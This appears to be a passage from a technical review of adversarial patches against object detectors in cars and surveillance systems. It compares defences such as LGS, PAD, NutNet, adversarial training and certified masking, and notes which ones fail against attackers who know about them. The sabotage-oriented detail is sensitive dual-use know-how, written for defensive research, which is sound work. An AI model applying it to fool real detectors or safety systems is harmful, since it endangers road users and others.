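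None of the three accounts of noRecognition gives a success rate over repeated passes, results from several cameras, or a test after a software update. Cluley notes that a person watching the footage would still see the car, and Carscoops adds that its pattern would make it easy to pick out from a million others.

### A security risk, a privacy tool or a laboratory result?

Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published the day before Swearingen unveiled his project, called such clothing potentially "mostly security theater". The post argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested design could stop working when the recognition software changes. People who wrongly believe they are hidden may take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and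 colleagues, 2026) evaluated disguises in real-life conditions and concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* had already made this objection to the first wave of such shirts.

People who consider patches a present risk can point to the car that failed to recognize stop signs in every run of two attacks. In their original papers, those attacks transferred to other models in fewer than half of cases, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than academic models. The average attack success rate of 6.67% also understates the risk to someone who owns the vulnerable model.

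Much of the disagreement depends on who chooses the test, because the same transfer rate can make a patch a credible means of sabotage but a poor form of protection. A saboteur can try several patches on one model of car, keep the one that works and strike at a convenient place. Two successes in six attempts on one car's stop-sign function may be enough for that attacker. Someone who wears a patterned shirt for privacy has to fool every camera on the route, including ones they never notice, and usually can't tell when the shirt has failed.

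Updates also affect the two groups differently, because a saboteur can test again before acting, while the wearer may go on trusting a shirt that stopped working months ago. None of these studies measured how long a printed pattern keeps working on a product that receives regular updates.

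## How do these trade-offs shape defences?

A manufacturer that updates a detector can also add a defence. Attackers who use printed patches have fewer patches to choose from than attackers who can edit pixels directly, because a printed patch has to work in many views and scenes, even after the printer and camera alter it.

Hingun and colleagues measured how much it helps the defender when one patch must work on many traffic signs. They used 10-by-10-inch patches to attack detectors trained to resist patches. On Faster R-CNN, patches made for individual signs succeeded 16.0% of the time, while patches that had to work on every sign of one type succeeded 5.1% of the time. On DINO, the rates were 2.7% and 0.1%.

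Robustness to transformations helps the attacker, because a patch trained to survive blur and compression is also likely to survive a defence that blurs or compresses the image.

### Filters that suppress fine detail

FD-JPEG, a defence designed against faint noise, compresses the whole image. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested it on Faster R-CNN against patches optimised with the defence in place. FD-JPEG lowered AP from 36.99% to 30.84% under attack and from 96.21% to 90.34% on clean images. Compression keeps large, high-contrast shapes, so it probably removed more of the detail the detector uses to find people than of the patch.

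Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) smooths only the regions where pixel values change most sharply. In tests reported in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it raised a Faster R-CNN model's mAP from 3.84% to 96.06% against a noisy patch, but only from about 65% to 70% on average against six natural-looking patches. The patches differed in placement as well as smoothness. The noisy patch was in a corner of the image, while the natural-looking ones covered people, so removing them could not restore everything.

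The smoothness penalty (TV) makes patches harder for such filters to detect because it removes the fine detail they rely on. The two checkerboards from the section on smoothness illustrate this. A filter that compares the pixels within each 2 by 2 square detects strong differences throughout the one-pixel checkerboard but none in the block pattern, where every such square is uniform. It detects the block pattern only after replacing each square with a single value and comparing again.

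Zhang and colleagues base their defence on this repeated comparison, called a wavelet decomposition. The defence blurs regions with unusually strong detail at any of three scales. Two kinds of adversarial pattern had stronger detail than ordinary image regions at the five finest of six scales, so a smoother patch may still stand out at coarser ones. On a detector already trained to resist faint noise, AP under attack was 55.46% without the defence, 75.67% with only its finest scale and 88.00% with the full defence.

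Using coarser scales can make detection worse, because people's outlines appear at those scales too. When Zhang and colleagues ran the detector on a single filtered image, average precision peaked at 81.46% with two scales and fell to 58.99% with five. The full method avoids this by running the detector on four versions of each image and combining the results, which raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

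### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences locate the patch and paint over it. SAC trains a network to label patch pixels, and NAPGuard trains a patch detector. Jedi looks for regions with unusually high information content, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike those in clean images.

PAD needs no training on patches. It measures how well each small window of the image can be predicted from its neighbours, since a patch usually has little to do with its surroundings. It also recompresses the image at several quality settings, because a region from a different source changes differently under compression. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines the suspected patch, and PAD fills that area with black. On Faster R-CNN, PAD raised average mAP against the six natural-looking patches to about 84%. mAP on clean images changed by less than half a point on the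 three detectors reported.

The compression clue arises partly because patches are tested digitally. A patch pasted into an image has its own compression history, while a printed patch is captured by the same camera as the rest of the scene and so shares its compression history. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the clue is weaker in photographs, where the comparison with neighbouring windows matters more.

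Even perfectly removing a patch can't restore what it covered. This leaves the equivalent of a black control patch, and in tests by Wu and colleagues, plain grey patches alone lowered AP considerably.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tests 11 defences against 94 patches, which were made using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors and applied to 94,000 images. The table gives AP (%) for people under hiding attacks for six of the defences.

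| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |

LGS did fairly well on average, even though the training objective Zheng and colleagues give for their patches includes a total variation (TV) penalty, which favours smooth patches. Ordinary smoothing evidently doesn't defeat a fine-detail filter when the attacker hasn't planned for the filter. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video.

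Zheng and colleagues also found that accurate patch localisation is a poor measure of a defence. They score localisation by intersection over union, the area shared by the true patch and the predicted mask divided by the area covered by either. For a 100-pixel patch, a mask that covers the whole patch plus 300 background pixels scores only 25% but removes the whole patch, while a mask that covers half the patch and no background scores 50% but leaves the other half in place. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, with average localisation, protected the detection of people best.

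### Frequency or unfamiliarity?

Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because of their data distribution, meaning that they look unlike the patches defences are designed for. Earlier researchers thought the difficulty arose because the patches' fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. The table gives AP in per cent for two ordinary patches and two natural-looking ones, GNAP and DM-NAP.

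| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

Ordinary and natural-looking patches differed little in high-frequency content. The ordinary patches were close to one another in Fréchet Inception Distance, and the natural-looking ones were farther away. This metric measures how far apart sets of images are in the features a neural network extracts.

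Part of the effect is that natural-looking patches are weaker attacks, so a defence has less detection performance to restore. With a defence in place, the detectors nearly always found people better against natural-looking patches than against ordinary ones.

However, weakness can't explain why SAC restored almost nothing. Its masks overlapped T-SEA patches by 21% but GNAP patches by only 0.07%. The other two defences that learn from example patches, NAPGuard and Adyolo, also located natural-looking patches much less accurately. PAD, which doesn't learn from patches, located GNAP about as well as T-SEA. These results support Zheng and colleagues' explanation, at least for defences trained on known patches.

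Retraining those three defences on the new dataset raised AP by an average of 15.09 percentage points across seven attacks. One result, SAC's rise from 4.17% to 71.29% against an unfamiliar patch, pulls up the mean, and the median gain was only about 8 points. Retraining also doesn't test the explanation decisively, because a network that sees more patches could learn better frequency clues too.

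The comparison of natural-looking and ordinary patches leaves out LGS, the defence that depends most directly on fine detail. Frequency may therefore still explain why filters like LGS perform poorly, even if it doesn't explain why trained patch finders fail.

### Training the detector on patches

Adversarial training makes the detector itself more resistant. If $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights and $\ell$ for its ordinary training loss, which is high when it detects badly, the objective is

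$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{P}\;\ell(\theta, x, P)\Big].$$

Each training step strengthens the patches against the current detector and then adjusts the weights to detect objects despite them.

Hingun and colleagues used this as a baseline defence in 2023. Their smallest patches then succeeded on 0.1% to 12.7% of signs, depending on the detector, compared with 28.0% to 39.2% before. The largest patches still succeeded on 53.6% of signs for Faster R-CNN and 64.3% for YOLOF, but only 4.3% for DINO. The DINO result is a little suspicious, because the hardened model scored higher with small patches (80.6% mAP) than without any (74.2%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the patches. They say the defence lowers clean mAP by about 5 points, but their main results show no such drop.

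A later method, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), trains the detector on images that combine small patches with faint noise over the whole image. Training on the patches alone didn't help, with AP under attack at 35.4%, compared with 37.3% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most damaging parts of each patch raised it to 77.6%. Clean AP fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for training on noise alone, and the method adds no computation when the detector is in use.

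The gain depends on the detector. For FCOS, Li and colleagues emphasise a gain of 28.1 points over noise training, but noise training had left the model much weaker than ordinary training did. Compared with ordinary training, AP under attack rose by only 4.1 points, from 53.9% to 58.0%.

Adversarial training and filtering can reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues found that patches needed stronger contrast to fool a detector trained on faint noise, which makes them easier for a filter to find. Against informed attackers, AP was 58.78% with their filter alone, 55.46% with noise training alone and 88.00% with both. Tests on easy images can miss the accuracy a defence loses on clean images. The combination left clean AP unchanged on the INRIA pedestrian images but lowered a stricter version of mAP from 37.4% to 34.9% on the harder COCO dataset.

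### Guarantees for any patch of a given size

A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer on a particular image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for any image classifier, using masks placed so that at least one fully covers the patch wherever it is.

The classifier first labels the image once with each mask. If all the labels are the same, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority label and adds every possible second mask. It returns a minority label only if that label stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label.

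If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence also labels the attacked image correctly. The mask that covers the patch gives the correct label whatever second mask is added. A dissenting mask with a wrong label fails its check, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is a dissenting mask and passes its check, so the defence returns the correct label.

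On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the method gives the correct label and the guarantee holds.

Traffic signs are harder to defend because a mask can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) certified only 4.8% of images with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Training it on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Certifying one image took 666 passes through the classifier.

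Their guarantee covers patches up to 15.6% of the image's width. Even the smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues used spans 21% of a 48-inch stop sign, so the guarantee would not cover it if the sign filled the image.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks, so computation grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically. It reports up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. The method places masks so that exactly *k* of them cover any patch, and when labels disagree it accepts one that appears exactly *k* times. A wrong label could also appear *k* times, so the guarantee must depend on further conditions that rule this out.

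Certified defences do not benefit from the constraints on physical patches, because the proof covers every possible pattern, including ones that no printer could produce or that would work from only one angle. This is partly why certified accuracy is so low. An attacker can also print many copies of a universal patch, which can undermine a guarantee that assumes a single patch. Jing and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, often did worse than no defence when every person in the image carried a patch.

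### Comparing frames and sensors

A system can also check whether its detections are consistent over time. Storing earlier detections, as three of the commercial cars did, should make objects harder to hide but may preserve false detections. Tracking software could raise an alarm when an object stops being detected without having moved out of the picture.

A second sensor helps if it doesn't respond to printed colour. For example, a laser scanner measures a person's shape, so a mismatch with the camera is a warning sign. But attackers can target both sensors, as Long and colleagues did with detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Zheng, Zhang and Li and their colleagues all score images one at a time, so their results can't show how much either kind of check would help.

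### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence against existing patches gives only an upper estimate of its strength, because an attacker who knows the defence can search for a patch that defeats it. The table compares AP on Faster R-CNN in two studies. Zheng and colleagues averaged AP over many patches made without regard to the defence, while Zhang and colleagues used Thys and colleagues' method to optimise patches with each defence in place.

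| Defence | Uninformed attackers (%) | Informed attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37 | 36.99 |
| NAPGuard | 85.81 | 47.00 |
| LGS | 80.55 | 24.76 |
| Jedi | 68.08 | 64.40 |
| SAC | 65.78 | 57.72 |

The two defences that did best against uninformed attackers did worst against informed ones, though the size of each drop is only approximate because the studies used different patches. With LGS, the detector did worse than with no defence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Jedi holds up better because effective patches commonly have high information content, so an attacker who reduces it also weakens the patch.

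They also found that PAD resisted informed attacks, and attribute this to a complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to use. This is weak grounds for confidence because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018, blocked gradients can make a model look robust until someone finds a better attack.

Physical tests rarely include attackers who know about the defence. Zhang and colleagues' defence reached an average precision of 100% on videos of people in adversarial clothing, but the clothing's designers had optimised it against an undefended detector. Noise training alone scored at least 99%.

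### What robustness tests should vary

Viewing conditions matter for defences as much as for attacks. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences did worst within 30° of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light. PAD performed worse than many of the other defences because it often misidentified people as patches. The test used 540 frames, about 18 per patch, so the results for any one patch are rough.

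Tests of a defence at different distances need an undefended detector for comparison, because patches weaken with distance even without a defence. In these photographs, AP rose from about 60% to 85% as the camera moved away. Distance also makes the patch's pattern finer in the image, which changes the input to a filter.

The defences located larger patches more easily, but AP after the defence was lower for these patches. A test of a certified defence should include patches above its size limit, to show what happens when the guarantee no longer applies.

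Placement matters because a defence may learn where to expect a patch. *IPG* (2025) names varied placement as a reason robustness is hard to maintain. Li and colleagues place training patches at random within each object's box, so that the detector can't infer the box's location from the patch. Tests should also include patches beside the object, like the strips Woo and Lee placed around cars.

To test the effect of smoothness, researchers should train the same attack with several total-variation weights and measure each defence against every version. Zheng and colleagues compare attack methods that differ in much besides smoothness, so their results can't show how much smoothness alone helps a patch get past a defence.
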